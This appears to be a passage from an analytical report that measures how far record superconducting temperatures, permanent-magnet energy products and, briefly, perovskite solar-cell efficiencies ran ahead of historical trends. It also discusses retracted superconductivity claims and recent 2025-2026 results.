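The two discoveries could also reasonably count as one event. The second followed directly from the first, in the same family of materials, and a forecaster in 1980 would have had no reason to expect either. Under AI Impacts' method, the first discovery makes the second look smaller, because the new point at 35 K raises the average slope by a third. At the old slope, the 1987 step alone would equal 188 years of progress, and adding the 26 years from 1986 gives the total of 214.

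The size of the jump also depends on how the critical temperature is defined. In the new oxides, resistance fell over a range of several degrees, and researchers often quoted the temperature where the fall began. A deliberately conservative comparison uses 80 K for the yttrium compound, the bottom of its range, and 40 K for the strontium compound, which was a generous figure. The jump still equals 83 years of progress on a linear trend.

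The 1987 jump was well over ten years ahead of trend in every version in the table. It was also the largest step in the series, both in degrees and in proportion. It was more than a hundred years ahead only if one uses a linear scale or ignores the rapid early growth. The claim that 1986 was a discontinuity by itself is much weaker, and Grace did not count it as robust.

Record superconducting temperatures depend on what people have noticed as well as what they can make. In 1957 two chemists in New York State, Robinson Swift and David White, measured how much heat magnesium diboride absorbs at different temperatures and published the numbers as a table. When physicists plotted them in 2001, after a Japanese group had found that the compound superconducts at 39 K, they saw a small irregularity at about that temperature. If someone had followed it up in 1957, the 35 K oxide would never have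 been a record, and the yttrium compound would have been 41 years ahead of a linear trend and 12 years behind a logarithmic one.

### Whether progress stayed faster

AI Impacts also reports that the rate rose from 0.41 K a year before the yttrium compound to 5.7 K a year afterwards. The second figure needs some care because it runs from 1986 to the group's last data point, a hydrogen-sulphur compound that superconducted near 200 K in 2015, but only under very high pressure.

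At ambient pressure, the copper oxides raised the record quickly for several years but did not produce a lasting change in its rate of increase. The record rose from 35 to 133 K between 1986 and 1993, an average of 14 K a year, and more than half of that rise came in a single step. Grant gives the ambient record at the 2011 centenary as 138 K. That is a rise of 5 K in eighteen years, or about 0.28 K a year, slightly slower than the rate before 1973.

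### Why the surprise came a year before the jump

The 1986 compound surprised physicists because it was a ceramic whose undoped form is an insulator, whereas the best earlier superconductors had been metals. Its transition temperature was only modestly above the old record and within the 30 to 40 K that McMillan had thought possible. The yttrium compound raised the record much more, but by then physicists knew which kind of material to search.

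This order is not very surprising, because the first member found in a new family is unlikely to be its best, and once the family is known, many laboratories can try substitutions at the same time. Grace suggests another reason, that a modest material becomes famous only if someone finds it before the better ones. If Chu's group had made the yttrium compound first, the lanthanum compound would have been a minor member of the family and the record would show one jump of 214 years. The easier discovery can therefore get the larger score. Bednorz and Müller spent more than two years on failed samples before their 26-year advance, while the 140-year advance took other groups a few months.

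### Liquid nitrogen and the long wait for wire

The yttrium compound also superconducts above 77 K, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, which is cheap and easy to handle. The older superconductors needed liquid helium at about 4 K. Wu and colleagues kept their sample superconducting in a simple flask of liquid nitrogen. Far more laboratories could do this experiment than the few that could work with liquid helium. In 1973, niobium-germanium had reached a critical temperature above 20 K, the boiling point of liquid hydrogen, but this had no comparable effect, partly because magnets have to run well below their critical temperature. Fermilab's accelerator magnets, for example, ran at 4.6 K when the record critical temperature was 23 K.

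A superconductor stops superconducting if it carries too much current or sits in too strong a magnetic field, and both limits shrink towards zero as the temperature approaches Tc. At 77 K the yttrium compound is only 16 degrees below its Tc. Physics Today reported that an early sample at that temperature carried 1,100 amperes per square centimetre with no external magnetic field, which is not far above what ordinary copper wiring carries. The result was still welcome, because the strontium compound had at first carried less than 1 ampere per square centimetre.

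Turning the material into wire was harder than raising these numbers in a small sample. Niobium-titanium is a ductile alloy that manufacturers can draw into fine wire, but the copper oxides are ceramics and crack when bent. They also consist of many crystal grains, and current passes poorly between neighbouring grains that point in different directions. In the most successful method, manufacturers deposit a film of the oxide about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a flexible metal tape, over layers that align the grains. Long lengths of this tape became available only about twenty years after the discovery. Grant wrote in 2011 that engineers had demonstrated cables, generators and other power equipment, but that few if any had become working products.

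Fusion developers have since become large buyers of the tape. Tokamak fusion reactors confine hot gas with magnets, and their potential power output per unit of volume rises roughly as the magnetic field to the fourth power. In 2021 Commonwealth Fusion Systems and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a large magnet made from copper-oxide tape at 20 tesla. The niobium-tin coils of ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, are designed for about 12 tesla. By 2025 Commonwealth was assembling SPARC, a demonstration machine with eighteen main coils made from the tape. Hospital scanners still mostly use niobium-titanium.

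The 2021 magnet ran at about 20 K, far too cold for liquid nitrogen. Its designers cooled the tape more than 70 degrees below its critical temperature so that it could carry a large current in a very strong field. The 1987 paper had also given a sign of this ability, with an estimate that the compound could remain superconducting in fields of between 80 and 180 tesla near absolute zero. In a record series for usable magnetic fields, the advance would appear decades later than it does in the temperature series.

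## Superconductivity records since 1993 and which of them count

How much superconducting temperatures have risen since 1993 depends on whether records set under high pressure are counted with those set at ambient pressure. The ambient-pressure record stayed at 133 K for 33 years before reaching 151 K in March 2026. Physicists have reported superconductivity at up to 298 K (25°C) in samples squeezed between diamond anvils. Several comparable claims have been discredited, so an analyst also has to decide how much evidence to require before including a value.

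| Year | Material | Critical temperature | Pressure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Mercury-barium-calcium copper oxide | 133 K | Ambient | Accepted |
| 1994 | The same compound | 164 K | 31 GPa | Accepted |
| 2015 | Hydrogen-sulphur compound, H₃S | 203 K | 150 GPa | Widely accepted |
| 2019 | Lanthanum hydride, LaH₁₀ | 250–260 K | 180–190 GPa | Widely accepted |
| 2020 | Carbon-sulphur-hydrogen compound | 288 K | 267 GPa | Retracted in 2022 |
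| 2023 | Lutetium hydride with nitrogen | 294 K | 1 GPa | Retracted in 2023 |
| 2023 | LK-99, a copper-doped lead compound | 400 K | Ambient | Refuted |
| 2025 | Lanthanum-scandium hydride, LaSc₂H₂₄ | 298 K | 260 GPa | Preprint from one group |
| 2026 | The mercury compound after a pressure quench | 151 K | Ambient | Published by one group |

### Ambient pressure or any pressure

Squeezing a crystal pushes its atoms closer together and can raise its critical temperature substantially. The mercury compound gained about 30 K under pressure within a year of its discovery. But a sample in a diamond press is far too small to make a cable or a magnet, and its critical temperature usually drops back when the pressure is released. A series limited to ambient pressure is therefore closer to what engineers can use than one that includes pressurized samples, which tracks the highest temperatures at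 which any material can superconduct.

A series can include only records set at ambient pressure or records set at any pressure, as long as the analyst applies one rule throughout. AI Impacts measured the 1987 jump from the ambient record of 35 K, but ended its series with the hydrogen-sulphur compound under pressure. A consistent any-pressure series would include the 52 K that Chu's group had already reached by compressing the lanthanum compound. The yttrium compound would then be about 63 years ahead of trend ((93 − 52) ÷ 0.64 − 1) instead of 140.

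### The evidence a record needs

Physicists usually want to see resistance fall to zero, the expulsion of a magnetic field (the Meissner effect) and the same result from another laboratory. The first two are hard to establish in a diamond press. The samples are only tens of micrometres across and often contain impurities, as Zeng, Qin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Direct Validation of Superconductivity through Contact-Free Detection of Persistent Supercurrents*.

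To measure a very small resistance, experimenters pass a current through two contacts and read the voltage between two others. Yuan, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Review on zero-resistance phenomena in mixed phases*, describe how this voltage can fall to zero without superconductivity. They made samples that mixed a metal with an insulator. In about 3 percent of them, the measured resistance dropped sharply to around zero between 50 and 80 K, although magnetic tests found no superconductivity. As these samples cooled, the insulating grains stopped current from flowing between the voltage contacts, so the meter read zero. The false transition also shifted in a magnetic field, which physicists often take as a sign of superconductivity, though it shifted in no consistent direction.

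Yuan and colleagues suspect that the same fault lies behind some of the hydride results. Above the superconducting transition, the resistance of H₃S samples has ranged from 0.03 to 300 ohms, far more than differences in size could explain. Some lanthanum hydride samples have shown negative resistance below the transition. These are good reasons to distrust a single resistance curve, but they do not show that the hydrides fail to superconduct. Other evidence does not depend on the wiring. Experimenters have detected the Meissner effect in a cerium hydride at pressures up to about 140 GPa, using quantum sensors inside the anvil. Two groups independently found superconductivity in LaH₁₀, and *Superconductor discovery in the emerging paradigm of Materials Informatics* (2025) lists an yttrium hydride at 243 K as replicated too.

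Zeng and colleagues propose a test that needs no contacts. They cool a sample in a magnetic field, then remove the field. A superconductor keeps a current circulating, which produces a small magnetic field that vanishes abruptly when the sample warms past its critical temperature. They detected this field from crystals of the yttrium compound less than a tenth of a millimetre across. With a ferrite rod to guide the field, their sensor worked from about two centimetres away, roughly the distance from the middle of a diamond cell to the outside. They have not yet tried the test on a hydride under pressure.

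### How hydrogen cages raise the temperature

The hydrides appear to superconduct the same way mercury does, with vibrating atoms pairing up the electrons. Fast vibrations usually conflict with strong coupling, but hydrogen eases the conflict because its atoms, the lightest of any element, can vibrate fast even on fairly soft bonds.

Pure hydrogen is difficult to use because its atoms pair off into molecules that hold their electrons tightly. In the cage compounds, a metal atom such as calcium or lanthanum sits among many hydrogen atoms and gives them electrons. These electrons weaken the bonds within each hydrogen molecule by entering antibonding states. The hydrogen atoms then link into a cage around the metal, and electrons move through the network while interacting strongly with its vibrations. Very high pressure keeps the cage from falling apart.

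Theorists found these structures before experimenters made them. They predicted a calcium cage compound in 2012, and two teams made it about ten years later. They predicted superconductivity in LaH₁₀ in 2017, two years before its record. In 2024, *Predicted hot superconductivity in LaSc2H24 under pressure*, by He, Zhao and colleagues, reported a calculated critical temperature of up to 316 K for a compound with 30 hydrogen atoms around each lanthanum atom and 24 around each scandium atom.

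*Isotropic Superconductivity in Room-temperature Superconductor LaSc2H24* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later calculation by the same group, suggests why scandium helps. In the calculation, scandium stretches the bonds between neighbouring layers of hydrogen, which gives the compound about 25 percent more metallic hydrogen links per unit volume than LaH₁₀. Vibrations in LaH₁₀ act very strongly on some electrons and much less on others, whereas in the new compound the coupling between vibrations and electrons is stronger overall and varies continuously over a narrower range.

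### The 298 K result

Song, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K in Ternary La-Sc-H System*, reported making the predicted compound at Jilin University. In a chamber 10 to 15 micrometres wide, they placed a thin foil of lanthanum and scandium between layers of ammonia borane, which supplies hydrogen when a laser heats it. Attempts below about 250 GPa gave no improvement on LaH₁₀. At about 260 GPa, the resistance of the best sample began to fall at 298 K. This starting temperature ranged from 271 to 298 K across samples, and in two of them the resistance reached zero within the noise. A field of 9 tesla lowered the transition in one sample by 11 K, and three others showed a similar effect.

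In Physics World's *Ternary hydride shows signs of room-temperature superconductivity at high pressures*, Sven Friedemann of the University of Bristol, who was not involved in the work, called it "an important step forward". He thought the resistance and magnetic-field data strongly suggested superconductivity, but wanted to see other signatures of it. He also thought the X-ray data left some doubt about whether LaSc₂H₂₄ was the compound responsible. X-rays locate the heavy metal atoms well but barely detect hydrogen, so the team inferred the hydrogen content from the crystal's volume.

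The team had not detected the Meissner effect. It also had not replaced the hydrogen with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, which should lower the critical temperature if vibrations pair the electrons. At 195 GPa, one sample showed negative resistance over a range of nearly 50 degrees. Song and colleagues attribute this to a circuit fault, probably caused by the compound beginning to decompose. They say they ruled out a false zero by confirming that all four contacts still conducted. Yuan and colleagues remain unconvinced, and point out that the samples' resistance above the transition ranged from 0.05 to 200 ohms.

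By early December 2026, no other laboratory appeared to have reproduced the result, and it was still a preprint. The lack of replication is only weak evidence against the result, because few groups could attempt the experiment. The Jilin team told Physics World that it had damaged at least 70 pairs of diamonds. Another group has reported a drop in resistance at 274 K in a different lanthanum-scandium hydride at about 190 GPa, which somewhat supports the choice of elements but does not confirm the 298 K compound.

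### The 151 K result

The new ambient-pressure record was set in the same mercury compound as the old one. In *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*, Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026) tried to preserve some of the pressure-induced rise in critical temperature after releasing the pressure. At the University of Houston, they squeezed crystals of the compound, each about a tenth of a millimetre across, to between 10 and 30 GPa, where the critical temperature rises above 150 K. They then cooled the crystals to 4.2 K and suddenly released the pressure. At that temperature the atoms have little energy to return to their original arrangement. Quenching hot steel similarly traps a structure that slow cooling would lose.

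Four runs at 4.2 K left critical temperatures of 147, 147, 149 and 151 K, while a run at 77 K left one of only 139 K. The X-ray pattern showed the same crystal structure as before but had broader peaks, and the team thinks that strain or defects hold the compressed state in place. That state lasted at least three days in liquid nitrogen. It deteriorated above about 200 K, and warming one sample to room temperature lowered its critical temperature from 147 to 143 K.

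The 151 K figure is the temperature at which the resistance began to fall steeply. According to Science News' *When the pressure's off, this superconductor appears to break records*, the researchers did not explicitly show that the resistance reached zero. They did find that a larger current moved the whole transition to lower temperatures, as it should in a superconductor. A magnetic test on one sample outside the press indicated that about 78 percent of its volume was superconducting, but only below about 140 K. James Hamlin, an outside physicist at the University of Florida, told Science News that the claim was much more straightforward than the discredited ones because the material was already a well-known superconductor.

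Part of the 18 K gain may come from how the transition is defined. Before quenching, a piece of the same crystal that later gave 151 K showed an onset of 137 K under a slight pressure of 0.5 GPa, so the gain from onset to onset is about 14 K. The gain is about 13 K if measured from the 138 K that Grant gives for the ambient-pressure record in 2011.

Another sample showed a drop in resistance at 172 K, but the drop disappeared the next time the sample was cooled. Deng and colleagues could not reproduce it and did not claim it as a record. The ambient-pressure record still appeared to be 151 K in early December 2026.

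### Claims that failed

In October 2020, Ranga Dias of the University of Rochester and his colleagues reported in Nature that a compound of carbon, sulphur and hydrogen superconducted at 288 K. Nature retracted the paper in September 2022. Its editors said that the group had subtracted a background from its magnetic data using a non-standard method that the paper did not describe, and that critics had questioned whether the method was valid.

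Dias's group published a second paper in Nature in March 2023, on a lutetium hydride containing nitrogen. Conover and Riordon reported in Science News that the material seemed to lose its resistance at 294 K under only about 1 GPa, a pressure far easier to reach. Hamlin told Quanta Magazine that it was hard not to wonder whether the new work shared the problems of the old. A day after publication, according to the South China Morning Post, a Chinese-led team posted its own result for a lutetium hydride, which superconducted only at about 70 K and 218 GPa. Because that team had tested a different compound, its result raised doubts but did not settle the matter. Nature retracted the second paper in November 2023 after eight of its authors requested it, saying that the paper did not accurately describe the origin of the materials, the measurements or the data processing.

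In July 2023 a team in South Korea announced that LK-99, a lead compound doped with copper, superconducted at ambient pressure up to 127°C. The claim lasted about a month. The recipe needed only a furnace and common chemicals, and many laboratories tried it immediately. As Yuan and colleagues recount, the laboratories traced the drop in resistance to an impurity, copper sulphide, whose crystal structure changes near 400 K. Its resistance falls suddenly at that point but doesn't reach zero. Magnetic tests were little help, because different groups found almost every kind of magnetic behaviour in their samples, including partial levitation.

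These cases suggest that a false record lasts much longer when few people can check it. This is a reason to treat any high-pressure record from one group as provisional for several years.

### How far ahead of the trend

The formula from the earlier sections gives the following results. A negative number means the advance came later than the trend predicted. Each trend begins with mercury at 4.2 K in 1911, the first copper oxide at 35 K in 1986, or the mercury compound at 164 K in 1994.

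| Advance | Trend from 1911 | Trend from 1986 | Trend from 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₃S at 203 K (2015) | −1 | −19 | – |
| LaH₁₀ at 250 K (2019) | 21 | 4 | 21 |
| LaSc₂H₂₄ at 298 K (2025), previous record 250 K | 15 | 1 | 8 |
| The same, previous record 260 K | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| The same, counting the retracted 288 K | −1 | −4 | −3 |
| 151 K at ambient pressure (2026) | −22 | −32 | – |

The record rose by 198.8 K in the 104 years to 2015, or 1.91 K a year. At that rate, LaH₁₀ was (250 − 203) ÷ 1.91 − 4 ≈ 21 years ahead of the trend. Starting the trend in 1986 triples the yearly rate, because the rapid gains from the copper oxides then make up most of the trend, and the lead shrinks to four years. Starting in 1994 excludes those gains and brings the lead back to 21 years, but that trend is a single step between two records. On a logarithmic trend from 1911, LaH₁₀ was only about two years early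 and LaSc₂H₂₄ about one year late. LaH₁₀ can therefore reasonably be called a modest discontinuity, but the result isn't robust because the size of the lead depends on the trend chosen.

The case for LaSc₂H₂₄ is weaker. Its 15-year lead depends on the long linear trend, an unreplicated result and a previous record of 250 K. Science News gives the highest confirmed value as 260 K, which reduces the lead to ten years, exactly the threshold for a substantial discontinuity. Also using Friedemann's figure of 295 K for the new record reduces it to about nine years.

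The hydrides look more impressive taken together. The rise from 164 K in 1994 to 298 K in 2025 put the record about 39 years ahead of the trend up to 1994. But the hydrides achieved this in three steps over ten years, so it is closer to a burst of faster progress than a single jump.

The 151 K record is not a discontinuity on any of these trends. At the average rate for ambient-pressure records since 1911, a gain of 18 K would take about 11 years, and this one took 33. There is little reason to extend the slower trend of 1911 to 1973 instead, because copper oxides had already raised the record far above it by 1993. At that slower rate, the gain would take 59 years, which would make the record 26 years early.

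A withdrawn claim can create a false jump in a record series or hide a real one. If accepted, the 288 K claim of 2020 would have been about 16 years ahead of trend. With that claim in the series, the 2025 result adds only 10 K in five years and is no longer ahead of trend. Inside Science also reported a disputed claim of superconductivity at temperatures hot enough to boil water. If that value had entered the series, none of the later hydrides would have set a record. In the ambient series, LK-99 would have been 140 years ahead of trend, the same as the yttrium compound of 1987. Record series are especially sensitive to this kind of error because one false maximum keeps lower true values that come later from counting as records.

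### Discoveries that set no record

A new superconductor changes the series only if its critical temperature exceeds the previous maximum. In June 2026, Aalto University's *Researchers identify new superconductors, unlocking process that could yield thousands more* announced two materials that physicists had found with machine learning. Their critical temperatures are reportedly below 1 K, lower than the one measured for mercury in 1911, so they are not progress on this metric.

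The purpose of that work was to find superconductors more efficiently. Suitable metrics would be the number of new superconductors found per year or the share of predicted ones that superconduct once made. The hydrides hint at such progress. The calcium compound was first reported to superconduct about ten years after it was predicted, LaH₁₀ after two years, and LaSc₂H₂₄ after one, if that result holds up. But three successes chosen in hindsight cannot establish a trend, and a fair count would include the predicted compounds that nobody has managed to make.

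## Permanent magnets from steel to neodymium-iron-boron

Engineers compare permanent magnets mainly by their maximum energy product, which indicates how much magnet material a job needs. The record rose nearly sixtyfold in the century after 1917, through a series of quite different materials. The most famous advance, the neodymium magnet of 1983, arrived at about the time that would have been expected from the earlier trend.

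*Perspective and Prospects for Rare Earth Permanent Magnets* (Coey, 2020) defines the energy product as the area of the largest rectangle that fits under a magnet's demagnetization curve. This curve plots the flux density B left in the magnet against the strength H of an opposing magnetic field. To measure it, an experimenter fully magnetizes a sample, then applies a growing field in the opposite direction. The unit of energy product is the kilojoule per cubic metre (kJ/m³), and 8 kJ/m³ is about 1 megagauss-oersted (MGOe), the older unit.

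The opposing field matters because every magnet creates one inside itself, weak in a long bar and strong in a flat disc. A good magnet has to keep a high flux density in spite of it. If no field leaks away, the volume of magnet that a motor needs is

magnet volume = gap volume × (flux density in the gap)² ÷ (μ₀ × energy product)

where the gap is the space the magnet has to fill with its field and μ₀ is a physical constant. To produce 0.5 tesla in a gap of one cubic centimetre takes about 5 cubic centimetres of a 40 kJ/m³ magnet, or half a cubic centimetre of a 400 kJ/m³ one.

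### From particle shape to crystal structure

Most of the progress came from raising coercivity, the reverse field needed to demagnetize a material. Iron contains small regions called domains, each magnetized in one direction, and a reverse field demagnetizes the metal by moving the walls between them. In magnet steels, strains and small precipitates hindered the walls only slightly, so makers used long bars or horseshoes, shapes that keep the reverse field inside the magnet low.

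Alnico, an alloy of aluminium, nickel, cobalt and iron, gets its coercivity from the shape of tiny particles. Heat treatment separates the alloy into needles of iron-cobalt in a nearly non-magnetic matrix, and the magnetization prefers to lie along each needle. The matrix takes up space, which cuts the magnetization to about 60 percent of that of pure iron-cobalt, according to McCallum, Lewis and colleagues (2014) in *Practical Aspects of Modern and Future Permanent Magnets*. Alnico's coercivity is also still low enough that its magnets have to be long.

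Ferrites, which are oxides of iron with barium or strontium, rely on crystal structure instead. Their hexagonal crystals have one preferred axis, and turning the magnetization away from it takes a lot of energy. Ferrite magnets can therefore have any shape, including a flat disc. An earlier platinum-cobalt alloy also relied on its crystal structure, but it was far too expensive for general use. Ferrites' weakness is their low magnetization.

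In compounds of rare-earth metals with cobalt or iron, the cobalt or iron provides most of the magnetization, and the rare earth ties its direction to the crystal. Chemists could make pure rare earths in quantity only after the Manhattan Project had improved the methods of separating them. In 1966 Karl Strnat and a colleague found that yttrium-cobalt had an extremely strong preferred axis of magnetization, and samarium-cobalt magnets soon followed.

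Most of the values below come from Liu's *Sm–Co high-temperature permanent magnet materials*. The steel figure is from *Calculation of the magnetic properties of quarternary ThMn12-type compounds* (2023), and the highest neodymium figure is from *Database of novel magnetic materials for high-performance permanent magnet development* (2019).

| Date | Material | Energy product (kJ/m³) | Main source of coercivity |
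|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | Magnet steel | 8 | Strains and precipitates |
| 1940s | Alnico 5 | 40 | Particle shape |
| 1950s | Ferrites (never a record) | 12–28 | Crystal structure |
| 1960s | Improved alnico | 103 | Particle shape |
| 1968 | Samarium-cobalt, SmCo₅ | 147 | Crystal structure |
| 1969–70 | SmCo₅, fully dense | up to 159 | Crystal structure |
| 1977 | Samarium-cobalt, Sm₂Co₁₇ type | 240 | Crystal structure and fine precipitates |
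| 1983 | Neodymium-iron-boron, Nd₂Fe₁₄B | about 290 | Crystal structure |
| By 2019 | The same compound | 470 | Crystal structure |

### The cobalt shortage and two discoveries

In the late 1970s about 90 percent of the world's cobalt came from Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Unrest there helped drive the price up sixfold in two years, and magnet prices rose with it. Iron was the obvious substitute, but compounds of iron with a single rare earth had low magnetization, lost their magnetism at too low a temperature, or were unstable. Adding boron as a third element solved these problems.

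Livingston recounts in *Rare-Earth Magnets* that Russian metallurgists had already reported the crucial compound in 1979, in a study of which combinations of neodymium, iron and boron are stable. They apparently did not test its magnetic properties. Meanwhile, several American groups were making alloys of rare earths and iron by rapidly cooling molten metal. John Croat of General Motors found high coercivity in neodymium-iron, and a group at the Naval Research Laboratory added boron, a common ingredient in rapidly cooled alloys.

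Croat's group at General Motors and Masato Sagawa at Sumitomo in Japan independently discovered the neodymium magnet in 1982. Both companies described their magnets at a conference in Pittsburgh in November 1983. If either had failed, the other would still have announced the material there, so neither discovery alone advanced the field much.

Only Sumitomo's version set a record. Its engineers aligned the grains of a powder in a magnetic field before pressing and heating it. General Motors' first magnets had grains pointing in all directions, which cuts the ideal energy product to a quarter, or about 129 kJ/m³ for this compound, well below what samarium-cobalt had reached in 1977. With General Motors' process alone, the compound would have set a record later, once engineers had learned to align the grains.

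### The size of the neodymium jump

Between 1917 and 1977, the record rose from 8 to 240 kJ/m³, or 3.87 a year on a linear trend. The neodymium magnet added 50 kJ/m³ six years later:

(290 − 240) ÷ 3.87 − 6 ≈ 7 years ahead

On a logarithmic trend, the record had been growing by about 5.8 percent a year. A rise from 240 to 290 would take a little over three years at that rate, so the neodymium magnet came almost three years later than expected from the trend. The table gives the same calculation for the earlier materials, using 1940 and 1960 for the two alnico records, which Liu dates only by decade.

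| Advance | Years ahead, linear trend | Years ahead, logarithmic trend |
|---|---|---|
| Improved alnico (about 1960) | 25 | −6 |
| SmCo₅ at 147 kJ/m³ (1968) | 12 | −2 |
| Sm₂Co₁₇ type (1977) | 21 | 0 |
| Neodymium-iron-boron (1983) | 7 | −3 |

The linear column contains three substantial discontinuities, but they mostly reflect a poor choice of trend. A straight line fitted to a steepening curve makes nearly every new record look early. The logarithmic trend fits much better, and no advance is ahead of it.

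The dates are uncertain enough to change individual scores. *Permanent magnets including undulators and wigglers* (2011) puts the invention of the later alnicos in 1956. SmCo₅ was 6 years ahead of the linear trend if the 103 kJ/m³ record dates from that year, and 19 years ahead if it dates from 1965. Liu also mentions a refined samarium-cobalt magnet of 263 kJ/m³. If that appeared in 1981, neodymium was 5 years ahead of the linear trend and on time on the logarithmic one. The result for neodymium is fairly secure, since even a 470 kJ/m³ magnet in 1983 would have been only about six years ahead of the logarithmic trend.

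Coey (2011), in *Hard Magnetic Materials*, wrote that the energy product doubled roughly every 12 years over much of the twentieth century. This common statement is about right up to 1983. The table gives a doubling time of 12.2 years from 1917 to 1977 and 12.7 years from 1917 to 1983. Gnehm (1982), in *Permanent Magnets*, reported a rise of more than 25-fold in fifty years, which implies a doubling at least every 11 years.

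### How separate discoveries made a smooth curve

New magnet materials usually started out worse than the old ones. Strnat's first yttrium-cobalt magnets, in 1966, had an energy product of about 8 kJ/m³, no better than steel in 1917. His group reached 41 with samarium-cobalt in 1967, and researchers at Philips reached 147 in 1968. The best rare-earth magnet had improved about eighteenfold in two years, but the overall record rose by only 43 percent, because most of that improvement was spent catching up with alnico.

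A new superconductor's critical temperature can be measured as soon as someone cools a good sample, whereas a magnet's energy product depends on grain size, alignment and density as well as on the compound. Coey notes that optimizing a new magnet material takes decades. Each discovery therefore raises the record in many small steps, and by the time one material stops improving, another may have caught up.

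The trend depends on only a few families of material. Their timing was partly luck, and nothing guaranteed that another would follow. In 1982 someone extending the trend could have forecast a magnet of about 340 kJ/m³ for the following year, somewhat more than Sumitomo achieved, but could not have predicted the material from the trend. Gnehm, who worked for a magnet manufacturer, reviewed the prospects in July 1982 and discussed improvements to samarium-cobalt, but no magnet based on neodymium and iron.

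### What the energy product leaves out

Ferrites never set a record, but they removed the restriction on shape and are still the most common magnets by weight. Coey puts annual production at about a million tonnes of ferrites and 140,000 tonnes of rare-earth magnets. Ferrites cost roughly a tenth as much, and the two groups store about the same total magnetic energy. A series for energy product per dollar would probably show ferrites as a major advance, but it would require price records going back to the 1950s.

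The energy product can also understate a practical gain. Constantinides and De Leon (2017), in *Permanent Magnet Materials and Current Challenges*, compared the magnets needed to produce a field of 0.1 tesla five millimetres from the pole. A high-grade alnico magnet had to be 54 times as large as a neodymium magnet, although the neodymium grade has only about four or five times the energy product. Alnico partly demagnetizes itself in a compact shape, so the magnet has to be long, and much of that length adds little to the field.

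Ferrites fit the simple volume formula better. Livingston describes a hospital scanner that would need 21 tons of ferrite magnets or 2.6 tons of neodymium magnets, a ratio of about eight.

Samarium-cobalt magnets tolerate heat better than neodymium-iron-boron magnets and would still hold the record if magnets were compared at 300°C. Nd₂Fe₁₄B loses its magnetism at about 312°C, compared with 727°C for SmCo₅ and 920°C for Sm₂Co₁₇. According to Liu, the strongest neodymium magnets work only around room temperature, while special samarium-cobalt grades work at up to 550°C.

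Manufacturers can raise the maximum operating temperature of neodymium magnets to about 180–220°C by adding dysprosium or terbium, two scarcer rare earths. These elements increase coercivity but reduce magnetization, so a magnet that can withstand the heat of a car motor has a lower energy product at room temperature than one made without them.

### Why the record levelled off

Even a perfect magnet cannot have an energy product above μ₀M²/4, where M is the material's maximum magnetization. For Nd₂Fe₁₄B, M is 1.28 million amperes per metre, which gives a limit of 515 kJ/m³. The best magnets reach 470 kJ/m³, or 91 percent of that limit. Closing the gap would raise the energy product by less than 10 percent, a gain that would have taken under two years at the pre-1983 rate of progress.

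If the record had kept doubling every 12 years from 290 kJ/m³ in 1983, it would have passed the limit in about 1993 and reached about 3,500 kJ/m³ by 2026. Instead, its growth slowed around 1993. Coey wrote in 2011 that the record had not improved significantly in twenty years.

No known material could reach that. McCallum and colleagues report that an iron-cobalt alloy has the highest magnetization of any known material, 2.43 tesla. A perfect magnet made from it would have an energy product of about 1,175 kJ/m³, two and a half times the present record. At the old rate of progress, that increase would take only about 16 years. The alloy also has almost no coercivity of its own.

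One proposal is to embed iron-cobalt or a similar material in a matrix with high coercivity. The embedded regions must be no more than about 10 nanometres thick, and the matrix crystals must be aligned. When Coey reviewed the field in 2020, nobody had achieved both in a useful bulk magnet. Another candidate, a samarium-iron-cobalt compound, has a theoretical limit of 630 kJ/m³, but researchers had measured the properties behind that figure only in thin films. A uniformly magnetized film produces almost no field around it, so it cannot serve as a magnet.

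### Export controls and rare-earth-free magnets

Neodymium magnets replaced the dependence on cobalt with one on rare earths, most of which come from China. Dysprosium rose from about $100 a kilogram in early 2009 to $3,400 in August 2011, after China limited exports. Manufacturers responded by using finer grains and putting dysprosium only at the grain surfaces, where demagnetization tends to start. This progress does not appear in the energy-product record.

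China began requiring export licences for seven more rare earths in April 2025. They include samarium, dysprosium and terbium, according to Asiatopro's *中国のレアアース輸出規制はいま何が有効か* (2026). Broader controls in October 2025 covered five other elements and some foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. China suspended the October controls after trade talks with the United States, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The April licence requirements remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Neodymium is on neither list, so the lictence requirements mainly threaten the supply of heat-resistant magnets.

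The cobalt crisis led to a better magnet within about four years. The rare-earth crisis of 2011 had produced no comparable replacement by 2020, when Coey judged the search for strong magnets without rare earths less successful than the effort to use less dysprosium. Two candidates, iron nitride and an ordered iron-nickel alloy called tetrataenite, contain only cheap or fairly cheap elements. But their crystals hold the direction of magnetization too weakly to make efficient magnets in every shape, which is also alnico's main problem.

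Researchers have also grown cobalt as aligned nanorods, whose elongated shape strengthens the crystal's moderate preference for magnetization along one axis. A composite that was 54 percent cobalt by volume reached an energy product of 165 kJ/m³, between those of ferrites and neodymium magnets. By 2020, however, cobalt cost about as much as neodymium. Coey suggests that a new magnet in this intermediate range should cost no more than a dollar per joule of magnetic energy.

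## Perovskite solar cells and the record efficiency chart

Solar researchers track record efficiencies separately for more than two dozen kinds of cell, so an analyst can compare a new kind with its own earlier results, with a rival such as silicon, or with the best cell of any kind. The choice of comparison matters for perovskite cells, which have improved faster than any earlier solar material but have never held the overall efficiency record.

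Perovskites are crystals that share one arrangement of atoms. Bednorz and Müller's copper oxides have a version of it. The perovskites in solar cells usually contain lead, a small organic molecule, and iodine or bromine.

### Efficiency and its limit

Conversion efficiency is the share of incoming light energy that a solar cell turns into electricity. Light arrives in packets called photons. A photon with enough energy frees an electron inside a semiconductor and leaves behind a positively charged hole. Layers on either side of the semiconductor let electrons leave in one direction and holes in the other, so a current flows through an outside circuit.

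A material's bandgap is the energy needed to free one of its electrons. Photons with less energy than this pass through unused, while photons with more energy each free one electron and lose the surplus as heat. A smaller bandgap therefore gives more current but a lower voltage. In 1961, William Shockley and Hans Queisser showed how to calculate the highest efficiency this trade-off allows. For a single light-absorbing material in ordinary sunlight, the limit is 33.7 percent, according to LONGi (2026), a Chinese manufacturer that holds many of the current records. The limit is 29.43 percent for silicon and about 33 percent for perovskites, according to PVTIME's *27.87%! SolaEon Smashes Single-Junction Perovskite Efficiency Record*.

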